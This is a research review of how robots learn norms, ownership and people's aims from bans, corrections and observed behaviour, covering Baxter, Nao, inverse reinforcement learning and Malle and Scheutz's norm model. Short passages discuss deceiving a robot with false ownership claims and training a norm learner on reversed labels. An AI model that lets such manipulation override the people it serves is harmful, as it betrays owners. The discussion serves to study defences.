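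The robot's uncertainty about who owns an object affects how strongly it applies a rule. If Alexis is the only person the robot is tracking, and it is 75% sure that a wallet is hers, the rule against throwing away owned things applies to the wallet with a strength of 0.75. The robot obeys the rule if this number is above a threshold chosen by the user, so it would keep the wallet at a threshold of 0.7 and throw it away at 0.8. The number measures how sure the robot is that the wallet is owned, not how much the rule matters, although other researchers have built systems in which norms themselves vary in force. The stakes don't affect the number either, so the robot treats a wallet and a shopping list the same if each is 75% likely to belong to Alexis.

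### Widening and narrowing a rule

When a person forbids an action on one object, the program searches for a general rule that would explain the ban. It starts with a rule that forbids the action on everything, then adds conditions until the rule covers the forbidden object and as few permitted ones as possible. It adopts the rule only if the remaining conflict with permitted cases is small enough. When a person permits something that a rule forbids, the program searches for a part of the rule that covers the permitted object but few forbidden ones, and removes that part.

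An invented example shows both steps.

| What happens | Rule afterwards |
|---|---|
| The robot throws away a red can that belongs to nobody, and no one objects | None |
| Someone forbids it to throw away Casey's red mug | Don't throw away anything that has an owner |
| Casey lets it throw away her empty green bottle | Don't throw away anything that has an owner, unless it is green |

Ownership can explain the ban, but the mug's colour can't, because the can was red too. However, "don't throw away Casey's things" would fit these cases equally well. In the last row, Casey presumably didn't mind because the bottle was empty. But if the vocabulary has no word for "empty", the program has to use a condition it does have a word for, in this case green. Tan and colleagues want a robot to discard an empty soda can but not an unopened one, which their program could learn only if its designers had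 given it a way to detect whether a can was empty.

When someone states a rule outright, the program starts from that rule and may only add conditions to it. "Don't touch my stuff" could become "Don't touch my stuff when it is in this area" if the robot has already had permission to touch the speaker's things elsewhere, but it can't become "Don't touch anybody's stuff". The researchers justify this with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which people leave out details that the listener can fill in from context but don't usually name a particular case when they mean something more general. If a stated ban still conflicts with too many permitted cases after the program has narrowed it, the program doesn't add it. When someone states a permission, the program narrows it to avoid forbidden cases and then makes it an exception to the existing bans.

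### Working out an owner from a ban

A robot that already knows the rules can learn about ownership from a ban that doesn't mention it. If the robot must not throw away owned things, and someone stops it from throwing away a jar, the jar probably belongs to somebody. The program uses Bayes' rule:

P(owned, given the ban) = P(banned, if owned) × P(owned) / P(banned)

Suppose the robot assigns a 0.25 probability to the jar having an owner. Throwing away owned things is forbidden, so P(banned, if owned) is 1. The answer depends on whether anything else could explain the ban. In the second row below, another rule forbids throwing away red things, and the robot's camera gives a 0.4 probability that the jar is red, independently of whether it has an owner.

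| Other rules that might apply | P(banned) before anyone speaks | P(owned) after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.25 = 1 |
| One, with probability 0.4 | 1 − 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.55 | 0.25 / 0.55 ≈ 0.45 |

The 0.75 × 0.6 is the probability that neither rule applies. With a second possible explanation, the ban is much weaker evidence of ownership.

The certainty in the first row is suspicious because the robot would have reached it from any starting probability above zero, even one in a thousand. This happens because the formula assumes that the robot's rules include every reason a person could have for objecting, so someone who stopped the robot because the bin was full would convince it that the jar had an owner. If the program had allowed a one in ten chance that a person would forbid throwing away an unowned jar, by mistake or for a reason the robot didn't know, the probability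 that the jar was owned would have risen only to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1), or about 0.77.

An unexpected ban could also mean that a rule is missing. Ideally, the program would weigh both explanations together, but Tan and colleagues had no principled way to decide beforehand how likely each possible rule was, so they used a rough test. If more than 10% of people's instructions conflict with the current rules, the program looks for new rules. Otherwise it keeps the rules and changes its estimate of who owns what. A robot that has received fewer than ten instructions will therefore reconsider its rules after a single conflicting one, while a robot that has received a hundred will attribute the conflict to an owner it hadn't known about.

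### Twenty blocks on a simulated table

The researchers ran most of their tests in simulation, with 20 randomly coloured blocks and three people. Each person owned five blocks and nobody owned the other five. Ownership was fairly easy to guess because blocks with the same owner lay close together, and owners handled their blocks about every 10 seconds, while other people handled them about every 1,000 seconds.

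The robot had to learn three rules from permissions for individual blocks: not to throw away anything owned, not to pick up anything belonging to the second person, and not to collect anything red. The table shows how often the learned rules gave the right answer, averaged over 100 trials. The figures in brackets are F1 scores (1 is perfect), which combine the share of predicted bans that were real with the share of real bans that the rules predicted.

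| Share of permissions the robot received | Owners known for certain | Owners known with 40–80% certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.5% (0.995) | 88.9% (0.840) |
| 50% | 94.5% (0.875) | 84.2% (0.724) |
| 25% | 78.7% (0.523) | 76.1% (0.519) |

(The article's text gives the middle condition as 75%, but its results table gives it as 50%.) A robot that assumed everything was allowed would have been right 58.3% of the time, because on average the rules forbade 75%, 25% and 25% of the blocks for the three actions. The top row is weak evidence about new cases, since the robot had already heard about all 20 blocks. The bottom row is better evidence, but the results are worse. Accuracy was still above 75%, but the low F1 shows that the learned rules were often wrong about which actions were forbidden.

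The researchers read the learned rules and found that those from trials with more information and less uncertainty generally meant the same as the real ones. Under worse conditions, the rules often meant something else, even though many of their predictions were correct. This can happen because several different rules can fit a handful of examples. A person can at least see the mistake and correct it by stating the right rule. Seeing the mistake would be much harder with a robot trained by reward alone.

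In another test, the robot had to throw away or collect all the blocks without knowing the rules beforehand. The simulation corrected it whenever it broke a rule or held back unnecessarily.

| Task | Mistakes by the learning robot | Mistakes if it had assumed everything was allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Throw everything away | 6.32 | 15 |
| Collect everything | 6.30 | 8.75 |

The robot learned quickly, since it saw each of the 20 blocks only once. But the comparison in the first row is generous to the robot, because one that refused to throw anything away would have made only five mistakes, one for each unowned block, although it would have been useless for clearing a table. Counting mistakes also gives equal weight to a lost keepsake and an uncollected piece of rubbish.

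If nobody corrected the robot, it assumed its prediction was right and stored it as another example. That worked in the simulation, where every mistake was corrected. In a house, a robot that threw something away while everyone was out would record the action as allowed because nobody had objected.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether the robot could guess owners after receiving information about half the blocks. It was right about 90% of the time, whether or not it used bans as evidence of ownership. Bans could hardly have helped, because the robot learned the true owner each time it received a permission. The researchers report that the robot's program also inferred the correct owners when it received only permissions, but they omitted the figures because the result follows from Bayes' rule. The claim that a robot can infer ownership from a reprimand therefore rests on the mathematics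 and a test without published figures.

### Three demonstrations on a real robot

The work with the physical robot consisted of three filmed demonstrations in which the researchers played the users. According to Science News' *This robot learned not to mess with other people's stuff*, Tan had played only with the red blocks before the red block incident, so the robot inferred that they all belonged to the same person. It learned who that person was from the reprimand "That's mine."

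The robot would have cleared the table in the same way if it had only learned not to throw away red things. The next demonstration ruled this out. Jake Brawer, another of the researchers, told the robot to throw away a red block. It replied, "Sorry, I am forbidden to throw it away if it is owned by Xuan", using Tan's first name. Brawer then claimed the block as his alone and repeated the command, and the robot threw it away. The block was still red, so the rule must have been about Tan's property.

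In the last demonstration, the robot knew from the start who owned which blocks. The researchers forbade it to pick up three owned blocks and let it pick up one unowned block. From these four examples, it formed a rule against picking up anything that belonged to someone, and it then refused to pick up another of Tan's blocks. This refusal would also have fitted a narrower rule about Tan's things, but the program stores its rules in readable form, so people can check which one it formed.

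Matthias Scheutz, a robotics researcher who was not involved, called the work a good "first stab" but told Science News that it was an open question how well it would scale up to more realistic settings. A real kitchen, for example, contains far more kinds of object than a table of blocks. The robot also had help recognizing objects, because its software tracks them by printed tags, according to the code's documentation, Yale Social Robotics Lab's *OwnageBot*.

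### Refusals that programmers wrote in advance

A robot can refuse a command without having learned anything. *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) describes a small humanoid robot called Nao that checked a command before carrying it out. The paper lists five conditions for accepting a command: the robot must know how to do the task, be physically able to do it, be free to do it now, have an obligation to the person who asked, and not break any principle by obeying. The programmers wrote the rules about obligation and safety by hand.

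When a person told the Nao to walk forward at the edge of a drop, it refused because there was no support ahead. The person repeated the command, and the robot answered that walking forward was unsafe. Then the person promised to catch it. The robot accepted this as an exception to its safety rule and walked forward when told again.

The Nao's programmers had decided in advance that edges were dangerous, whereas Baxter's ban on throwing away Tan's blocks came from Tan. The two refusals still look much the same to an onlooker. One advantage of the Nao's program was that its obligations depended on whether the speaker was its supervisor or administrator, and Briggs and Scheutz also showed it refusing someone without the right authority. Both robots gave way when a person simply told them something that removed the objection.

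### How a false claim would fare

The designers had fixed much of what Baxter could do with a reprimand. They chose the conditions and actions that its rules could refer to and programmed it to obey the rules it learned, while a user set the threshold at which a rule took effect. The robot also had no way to judge whether a person's claim to own something was true. In the demonstration, Brawer could take control of Tan's block just by saying that it was his, and this would have worked even if he had been lying.

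Brawer's lie would remove the protection on Tan's block only if Brawer claimed to be its sole owner. If Brawer had claimed the block without denying that it was also Tan's, the program would have recorded them as joint owners. The rule protecting Tan's things would still have applied, and the robot should still have refused. A lie about one block could also lead to wrong estimates of who owns similar objects nearby, because the program uses people's claims to make those estimates. A false ban is usually less harmful. It might make the robot treat a piece of rubbish as someone's property and leave it on the table.

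A robot could treat a claim as evidence instead of fact. For illustration, suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance that a block is Brawer's, that owners claim their things 90% of the time when a robot is about to throw them away, and that other people falsely claim them 10% of the time. His claim should raise the probability to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 0.32. This change would suit Tan and colleagues' design, since their method for predicting owners can already learn from uncertain claims, but it would be difficult to estimate how often people lie to robots.

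Recognising the speaker would help with some lies. The OwnageBot documentation lists a typed command, "i am" followed by a name, that changes the robot's current user. *Toward Ownership Understanding of Objects* (Hashimoto, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that asks people who owns what and identifies the speaker, using cues such as a face and the direction of a voice, before it updates its records. Identifying speakers this way would stop Brawer from passing himself off as Tan, but not from claiming Tan's block as his own.

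Another approach is to give the robot moral principles that its teachers can't overrule. Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, tested a program that learns norms from what people tell it. They trained it on 133 descriptions of bad behaviour with the labels reversed, so that hitting people and eating with one's fingers both became obligatory. One version also had fixed principles, such as a ban on harming anyone. Their results suggest that this version could judge moral cases correctly while accepting the strange table manners. This protects a robot against bad rules, but not against false claims about who owns something. A robot with a fixed principle against destroying other people's property would still throw away Tan's block if it believed that the block was Brawer's. A robot that cared about Tan might hesitate, but Baxter had only a rule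 about Tan's things.

### What later systems can do

Tan and colleagues acknowledged that their robot could learn norms only about its own actions. It would not have objected if Brawer had thrown the block away himself. It also had no concept of borrowing and no way to choose between conflicting norms. Later researchers have worked on some of these limitations, mostly in simulation and often with large language models, whose vocabulary already includes words such as "borrowed".

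*Whose Is This?* (Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) focuses on borrowing and sharing. Its program, COIN, gives a language model a family's roles and a history of who used what, then asks the family about objects whose owner is uncertain. In a simulated home with three people and 34 objects, COIN identified exactly the right owner or owners for 98.8% of objects. A rule that assigned each object to its last user was right for 58.8%, and did especially badly with shared objects. The researchers call this rule "Tan-style", but it leaves out most of Tan and colleagues' program, including people's claims and the possibility of joint owners.

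Much of COIN's accuracy depends on asking questions. It needed an average of 28.4 for the 34 objects, and without them its accuracy fell to 57.4%, slightly below that of the last-user rule. It accepts the answers as true, so it is as easy to deceive as Baxter was. It also learns only who owns things, not what a robot may do with them.

Rules are still difficult to learn when people don't explain them. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put language models into simulated places such as a café, where they had to discover an arbitrary hidden rule. A red X appeared briefly on any character who broke it. After 200 steps, the researchers tested whether the model could complete tasks without breaking the rule. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its success rate rose to 90.7%.

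A red X is like a scolding without a reason. The models learned from it mainly when they received it themselves, less when they saw others punished, and almost not at all when they saw others go unpunished. GPT-5.6 Sol believed that it must not come too close to members of another group. It saw other characters do this 173 times without punishment, but kept the belief until it received an X for doing something else. Tan and colleagues' program could consider far fewer possible rules than the language models can, but it was built to narrow a ban whenever it learned of a permitted case. The language models don't reliably discard a rule when the evidence is against it.

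Current models are much better at following a rule that someone has stated. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models that controlled a simulated household robot, and reversed some of the house rules, for instance by having the robot serve children before elders. In 56 of the 57 cases where a model had followed the original rule, it also followed the reversed one. The benchmark also tests ownership. A robot may have to remember which of several similar cups belongs to the person asking, or tell a resident that she is about to take someone else's umbrella. Baxter could not have given that warning, because it had no rules about what people may take. The umbrella case is one of a group of tests about what other people know or believe, and the six models compared passed 66.1% of these on average. They passed 87.4% of the tests that included remembering whose cup was whose.

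## Inferring what people care about from their corrections and conduct

Baxter learned its rules from what people said, but people also show what they want through their actions, often when they couldn't easily state it as a rule. Someone who sees a robot carrying her coffee too high above the table will probably push its arm down, even if she has never thought about how high is too high. Inverse reinforcement learning lets a program use such evidence by inferring an aim that would explain what a person does. Researchers have used it to interpret pushes on a robot's arm and, more ambitiously, to learn how generous a group of people is.

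### Scoring an aim by what it predicts

The program needs a set of candidate aims, each of which assigns a reward to every situation. For each candidate, it calculates how likely someone with that aim would be to do what the person actually did. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, use a common formula for this:

probability of an action, given an aim ∝ e^(value of the action under that aim)

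The value of an action is the total reward it should lead to, and e is about 2.718. The formula assumes that people usually do what serves their aim best, and that the more reward a mistake loses, the less often they make it. The program then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each aim, much as the action-signalling dogs did with praise.

Suppose a robot is carrying a cup for a person who may want only the shortest path, or may also want the cup kept low. The robot initially assigns a probability of 0.1 to her wanting the cup low, as a simulated robot did in one of Losey and colleagues' tests. The other numbers here are invented. Leaving the arm alone is worth 0 to her either way. Pushing it down takes effort and lengthens the path, so it is worth −1 if she wants only a short path, but 2 if she also wants the cup low.

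| | Wants only the shortest path | Wants the cup low |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that she pushes | e⁻¹ / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.27 | e² / (1 + e²) ≈ 0.88 |
| Probability of the aim at the start | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| After one push | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| After two pushes | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| After three pushes | 0.20 | 0.80 |

After one push, the probability that she wanted the cup low is 0.10 × 0.88 / (0.10 × 0.88 + 0.90 × 0.27), or about 0.27. If she had instead left the arm alone at the first opportunity, that would also have been evidence, and the probability would have fallen from 0.10 to about 0.02.

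The program can only choose among the candidates it has. If she pushed the arm down because it was blocking her view of the television, this program would still conclude that she wanted the cup low.

### A push on the arm

A push made Deechee frown, but most robot arms give way like a spring and return to their planned path when the person lets go. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017) argued that people usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so the push should change what the robot does next.

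The full calculation is too slow for a moving arm, so their program takes a shortcut. It bends the planned path smoothly around the point where the person pushed, and treats the result as the path she wanted. Then it compares the two paths on each feature, such as distance from a laptop, and adjusts the weight that says how much the feature matters:

new weight = old weight + rate × (feature on her path − feature on the robot's path)

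The arm plans the rest of its movement with the new weights. If nobody pushes, the two paths are identical and the weights stay the same, so this version learns nothing.

In a simulation by Losey and colleagues, a robot that changed its weights learned to keep coffee away from a laptop after four corrections, while one that only changed its path needed more. They also point out that if a robot learns from being corrected to move closer to one table, it will move closer to a second table as well.

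Bajcsy and colleagues tested the program with ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds. A robot arm carried a cup but tilted it, held it too high or took it over a laptop, and the participants had to correct it. They did each task twice with the learning arm and twice with an arm that gave way when pushed and then returned to its path. With the learning arm, they pushed less hard and for less time, and the cup's movement was closer to what the experimenters had asked for. They rated how well each arm understood them on a seven-point scale, giving the learning arm an average of 5.1 and the other arm 1.7. They did not find the learning arm more predictable. One participant said that after a hard enough push it would sometimes "fall into another mode" and do things correctly.

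The experimenters chose the aim for each task and showed participants the movement they wanted. They also programmed the arm with the two features that could matter, the length of the path and one other, such as height above the table, so the arm had to learn only one number in each task. The experiment shows that people can convey this number by pushing the arm, but not that the arm could discover which of the many things in a kitchen a person cares about. Bajcsy and colleagues also left open when an aim learned in one task should carry over to another.

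With more features, clumsy pushes become a problem. Someone who pushes the arm down may also pull it towards herself, and the program will learn that she wants the cup closer to her. Losey and colleagues simulated a person with this habit. The simulated person had to correct the arm at 5.24 time steps on average when the program updated every feature that had changed, and at 3.56 when it updated only the feature that had changed most. This improvement depends on people correcting one thing at a time.

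*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) examines the timing of people's corrections to a robot arm as a further clue to what they want, using 3,585 corrections by 120 people. The researchers told participants that the arm was learning from them, but it was following a fixed plan. The recordings therefore show how people correct a robot they believe is learning, but not how they would adapt to one that actually learns.

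### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

When a person drags a robot's arm away from a laptop, they also move it away from whatever is beside the laptop, lengthen its path and change its posture. Any of these could be what the person wanted. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes that the person move the laptop instead. The robot repeats the same movement while the person rearranges the scene until the movement is acceptable. Since the robot's motion hasn't changed, moving the object must be what made it acceptable.

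Their program learns from "traces", sequences that run from a bad arrangement to an acceptable one. It looks for a measure of badness that falls along every trace. In three simulated scenarios, the researchers compared several versions of the program and an earlier method that described the objects in less detail.

In the second scenario, which is the most informative, a cup stood next to the laptop, but only the laptop mattered. None of the programs learned this from traces in which the arm moved. They all marked the area where the laptop and cup had originally stood as bad. One version did learn from traces in which the laptop moved, and it avoided roughly the right area around the laptop in its new position. This version used measurements that the researchers had defined, such as the distance from the robot's hand to each object. Versions that worked out such relations for themselves avoided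 too wide an area.

In the third scenario, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when it was carrying an open cup. The versions that had done worse with the laptop did best here and learned that a closed cup was harmless. But these traces came from moving the arm, so the result is evidence for describing objects in more detail, not for rearranging the scene. The researchers had also given the programs the categories "open", "fragile" and "hot" in advance.

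Ngui and colleagues produced the traces themselves, without volunteers, and plan to study later how people choose between moving the robot and moving the objects. An edit can also be ambiguous, because moving a laptop changes its distance from both the cup and the edge of the table. In a home, people also move things for reasons unrelated to the robot. The owner who takes her father's mug off the counter may be protecting it from the robot or preparing to dust.

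### How generous a group is

Andrew Meltzoff, whose work on babies influenced several of the earlier robots, was on a team that applied the method to culture. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, the team (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked whether a program could learn a group's level of altruism by observing its members, as a child might. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino. Earlier research had described Latino people in the United States as more group-oriented, so the team expected them to share more.

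The participants played a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two chefs make onion soup in neighbouring kitchens. The chef on the left has onions close to the stove, while the one on the right has to walk much further to get them. The left-hand chef can help by putting an onion on a bridge between the kitchens, but this leaves less time to make soup. Participants played on the left in the first of three one-minute rounds. They didn't know that the other chef was a program, which called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed.

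In that round, Latino participants shared about one onion for every four soups they delivered (0.24 per soup), and White participants about one for every seven (0.14 per soup). The difference was statistically significant, but by the published statistics, group membership accounts for only about 4% of the variation in sharing. The groups also differed in gender balance, with women making up 78% of the White participants and 52% of the Latino ones, and the researchers note that gender and political leaning also influenced behaviour.

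The researchers then cut the recordings of the first round into 2,958 short pieces. Each began when a player picked up an onion and ended when the player put it in the pot or on the bridge. Of these, 476 ended at the bridge. One program learned from the Latino players' pieces and another learned from the White players' pieces. For comparison, a third program learned only from pieces that ended in sharing, and a fourth only from the rest.

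Each program started with an arbitrary reward function and worked out how a chef who maximised it would move. It compared how often this chef and the human players were in each situation, adjusted the reward function to reduce the difference, and repeated this. The reward function could depend on 18 numbers the researchers had chosen to describe the kitchen, including whether there was an onion on the bridge.

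Both programs learned to value onions in their own pot. The one that had learned from Latino players assigned more reward to an onion on the bridge and to the other chef holding one. It also valued sharing, relative to cooking, more than the other program did, both in the original kitchen and, without further training, in six rearranged kitchens. Nobody had played in the new kitchens, so the comparison shows that the difference between the programs persisted there, but not that people from the two groups would have differed.

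### From onions to money

The researchers also tested the learned rewards in a different situation. An agent with an income had to decide at each step whether to give one unit of money to a poorer agent. Both had unpredictable expenses, and the richer agent received a penalty if its money ran out. In 100 rounds of 100 steps, the agent using rewards learned from Latino players donated more often than the one using rewards learned from White players. Both donating agents tended to give more when they had plenty and the poorer agent had run out.

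The researchers made the connection between onions and money themselves. They matched "other agent has onion" to "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" to "I have the resource", then carried over the numbers. The result looks like a value that guides many different actions, which a child might carry from the kitchen to the playground, but here the transfer depended on the researchers' matching.

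| Source of the rewards | Reward when the other agent has money | Reward when the agent itself has money |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces without sharing | 0 | 1 |
| White players | 0.08 | 1 |
| Latino players | 0.27 | 1 |
| Pieces with sharing | 1 | 1 |

The agents learned when to donate by trial and error over 100,000 practice rounds, with these numbers as their reward. An agent that gets 0.27 for each step on which the other has money has more reason to donate than one that gets 0.08, so the order of the results is unsurprising. The test shows that a reward function is easier to reuse than a record of movements, since a record of where chefs walked wouldn't help an agent decide whether to give money away. It doesn't show that the program recognised a second situation as calling for generosity.

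Generosity also required less sacrifice in the new game. The rewards depended only on whether each agent had any money at all, so an agent with 15 units lost nothing immediately by giving one away, whereas a chef who shares an onion always loses time.

Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they matched the features by hand. They also suggest having Latino and White participants play the donation game, because if people behaved differently from the programs, the programs would be culturally misaligned. People might behave differently, since the researchers cite a study in which Maasai men played a standard trust game differently when the experimenter framed it in terms of a local tradition of gifts.

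An earlier version of the work, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), proposed that an agent should acquire a community's "moral, ethical, and cultural codes". The experiment covers one kind of helping in one game. In a University of Washington announcement (2025), Rajesh Rao, one of the researchers, said he expected the method to scale with a larger amount and variety of data from each culture.

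The human players came closer than the programs to learning altruism as a child might. In the second round, they played on the disadvantaged side, and half of them received onions from the other chef. When they returned to the easier kitchen, those who had received help shared about twice as much as before, while the others hardly changed how much they shared. The programs learned only from the first round and never needed anyone's help.

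### Whether conduct reveals a norm

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, had already criticised the idea that machines could learn ethics this way. They argue that people judge an action partly by the intention and reasons behind it, the norms that apply, and what the person would have done in other circumstances. For example, one person may call a nurse for a patient in pain and another may hold the patient's hand, though both are following the same norm.

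The same behaviour can also come from different motives, as in the onion game. A player might have shared out of generosity, because ignoring a call for help seemed rude, or to see what the bridge did. Sharing didn't cost the players money, since their pay didn't depend on how many soups they delivered. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only behaviour, not what people believed or intended.

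A program can also learn bad behavior from the people it observes. Arnold and colleagues describe a shop with a $30 trinket that is worth $60 to the shopper. Buying it leaves the shopper 30 ahead. Stealing it brings 60, minus a penalty of 100 if the staff notice. Stealing therefore leaves the shopper better off than buying, on average, whenever the chance of getting caught is below 30%, and a program that observes such shoppers will learn to steal. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) raises the same concern about any system that imitates people. The criticism is fair, but children face the same risk, and so would a program that learned explicit rules by watching thieves.

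Their more technical objection concerns norms that depend on what happened earlier. Their example is abstract, but a similar case is a robot that carries dishes between a kitchen and a dining room through a hall. In the hall, it should go on to whichever room it hasn't just left. If the robot records its situation only as "in the hall", no reward function based on that record can produce the right behaviour. The robot will go the wrong way half the time, however many correct trips it has observed.

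Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, object to adding the previous room to the record because designers would have to know in advance which parts of the past matter, and would then practically know the norm already. If the robot recorded its entire past instead, it would never be in the same situation twice and could not learn from earlier cases.

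They illustrated this with a simulated care robot that should help a person only if her most recent signal gave consent. After observing correct behaviour, a program using inverse reinforcement learning did the wrong thing on 30% to 70% of steps in each of 500 trials. They attributed these errors to the robot's record, which included a signal only at the moment the person gave it.

The simulation supports their argument less well than the dishes do. The robot's record also included whether it had given care on the previous step, so it could have followed the norm by obeying each new signal and otherwise repeating its last action. A reward for doing this would have taught it to. The program couldn't find that reward because it could attach rewards only to situations, not to the actions taken in them. The robot's actions had no effect on which signal came next, so under any such reward its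 best policy was either always to give care or never to give it. Each of these would be wrong about half the time, which fits the published results.

Kasenberg and colleagues' alternative also learns from behaviour. It searches for a logical statement that the observed behaviour satisfies much better than random behaviour would, and adds whatever memory that statement requires. They concede that someone must still supply the basic terms, such as "consent given", and that their program would take a long time to find a norm as complex as the one about consent. Both sides therefore agree that conduct can reveal something about norms, but they disagree about whether a program should record what it learns as numbers or as rules, which are easier for a person to question and correct.

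Researchers who prefer rewards have also tried to handle conflicts between norms. In *MORAL*, Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) combined several learned rewards and used people's preferences to decide how much each should count, in simulated delivery and emergency tasks. This helps a program balance norms, but the program still doesn't learn why people follow them.

### Knowing what someone wants and wanting it

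*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues against simply giving a robot a copy of a person's reward function, because a robot that learned that its owner wants coffee in the morning would then want coffee itself. The paper instead describes a game in which the person knows what she wants, the robot doesn't, and the robot's payoff is whatever reward she receives. The robot is therefore rewarded for bringing her coffee and has a reason to find out how she likes it.

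The programs in the altruism study adopted people's rewards as their own. The donating agent got a reward for having money because the players had wanted onions in their own pots. That design suits an experiment on whether a program can take on a group's habits, but a household robot built the same way might compete with the family for coffee.

In both designs, working out what people want is a separate step from acting on it. Somebody who wanted to hurt the owner could work out from her behaviour how much she treasured her father's mug, and then break it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that the agent in the cooperative game uses its latest estimate of the person's reward function as its own, but that a designer could instead make that estimate one consideration among several.

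Bajcsy and colleagues' arm learned what people wanted from their pushes, but it helped them because its designers had programmed it to plan the path that scored best under the current weights. If they had programmed it to plan the path that scored worst, it would have learned just as much from the first push and used that knowledge to carry the cup over the laptop.

The learned weights resemble a value in that they guide movements nobody has corrected, let the arm trade one aim off against another, and keep working without further approval. But if someone now pushed the cup back over the laptop, the arm would treat the push as evidence of what people want and adjust its weights. An arm that serves coffee probably should work like that, although a friend who cared about the laptop would ask about the push before going along with it.

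## Teaching a robot the norms of a community

The arm that learned from pushes adjusted to whoever was pushing it. That would not be enough in a hospital, where a nurse may want a robot to hurry because she is impatient, or to knock because everyone on the ward expects it. Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and Matthias Scheutz, a roboticist at Tufts University, have worked with colleagues on how a robot could learn what a whole community expects. In *Learning How to Behave*, Malle and Scheutz argue that programmers could never write down the vast network of human norms in advance, so robots will have to learn many of them.

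### The parts of a norm

Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, break the definition of a norm down into five parts:

N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

| Part | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| S | The community | A hospital's staff and patients |
| C | The context | Bringing medication to a patient's room |
| A | The action | Announcing yourself |
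| D_f | The force of the demand, from −1 (strictly forbidden) through 0 (permitted) to +1 (strictly required) | 0.8 |
| P | How widely people follow it | 90% |

A preference has no force in this sense, no matter how many people share it, and a value is not tied to one action in one context.

Force and prevalence usually rise together, but in their 2019 paper Malle and colleagues explain why a robot needs both. When norms are changing, people may keep demanding something that fewer and fewer of them do. Other norms are widely followed because people benefit from following them, even though nobody insists on them much. If the staff of a ward demand hand-washing of each other but often skip it, a robot that only counted how often they washed their hands would treat the norm as weak.

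People also seem to share a sense of how strong a norm is. Malle's *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* reports four studies in which people agreed on the order of expressions such as "frowned upon", "unacceptable" and "forbidden". A teacher could therefore use such expressions to tell a robot roughly how much a norm matters, without giving a number.

Under the 2019 paper's standard, an agent obeys a norm only if it knows that others follow the norm and demand it of each other, and tries to follow it for those reasons. Baxter's rule about Tan's blocks would not qualify because the robot had no record of whether anyone else left them alone.

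### One reward for wishes and demands

Malle and colleagues' main objection to putting everything into one reward is that the robot can't distinguish one person's wishes from the norms of a community. Suppose a nurse scolds a robot for talking while she counts pills, and later for entering a room without knocking. A robot that learns from reward will do both less often. But the silence was her own wish, and knocking is a norm of the hospital. When a more talkative nurse takes over, the robot should start chatting again and keep knocking, but it can't work out from its reward numbers which scolding was about a hospital norm. Malle and colleagues add that a single reward also doesn't separate credit for good intentions from credit for good results.

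Malle and colleagues' second objection concerns means and ends. In the standard planning framework, called a Markov decision process, a robot moves between states and picks the actions that bring the most total reward. Telling a patient something politely and telling her bluntly both end in the state "information delivered", so politeness earns the robot no extra reward. The end states would differ if they included the patient's feelings, since politeness leaves her happier. Malle and colleagues answer that the robot would then have to keep track of people's feelings, whereas a robot with a norm of politeness could follow it without information about its benefits.

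This second objection seems too strong. The framework lets designers reward an action as well as its result, and the paper's notation for rewards includes the action. Designers could therefore give polite delivery a higher reward. The first objection still holds, because they would lose the record of why polite delivery was worth more.

Malle and colleagues propose to measure everything in terms of norm force instead. Efficiency becomes one more norm, for instance a mild one with a force of 0.3, and the robot looks for the plan that violates the norms least. It gets no credit for obeying norms, because it could then collect endless credit for everything it doesn't crash into.

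In an invented example, a robot arrives at a patient's open door with her medication. The norm of announcing yourself has a force of 0.8, being quiet has 0.4, and being efficient has 0.3.

| Plan | Norm it breaks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight in | Announce yourself | 0.8 |
| Call out, then go in | Be quiet | 0.4 |
| Wait for a nurse to announce it | Be efficient | 0.3 |

The robot waits. If a teacher tells it that delays matter more than it had estimated, and efficiency rises to 0.5, it calls out instead.

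A penalty is a negative reward, so the robot still weighs everything on a single scale when it chooses. The advantage is that it stores each norm separately, with a community and a context, so a person can find out which norm the robot broke and correct only that one. People can also say which of two norms matters more, while it is hard to say how much reward the robot should get for being polite compared with saving a minute.

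### What people think of when they see a library

A robot built this way needs some norms to start with. To find them, the researchers showed 80 online participants pictures from a set of eight everyday scenes, including a library, a beach, a restaurant and a cave. Each person saw four scenes and had 60 seconds per picture to type what one is "supposed to do here" or "not allowed to do here". The researchers then took the ten most common answers for each scene.

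Of the 80 prescriptions on these lists, 70 (87.5%) appeared for only one scene, while about half of the 80 prohibitions appeared for more than one. The 2020 paper says 37 prohibitions (46%) appeared for only one scene, but its breakdown of the repeated prohibitions adds up to 41, which leaves 39. That matches the 48.8% given in a fuller report, *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (Malle, Austerweil and colleagues, 2021).

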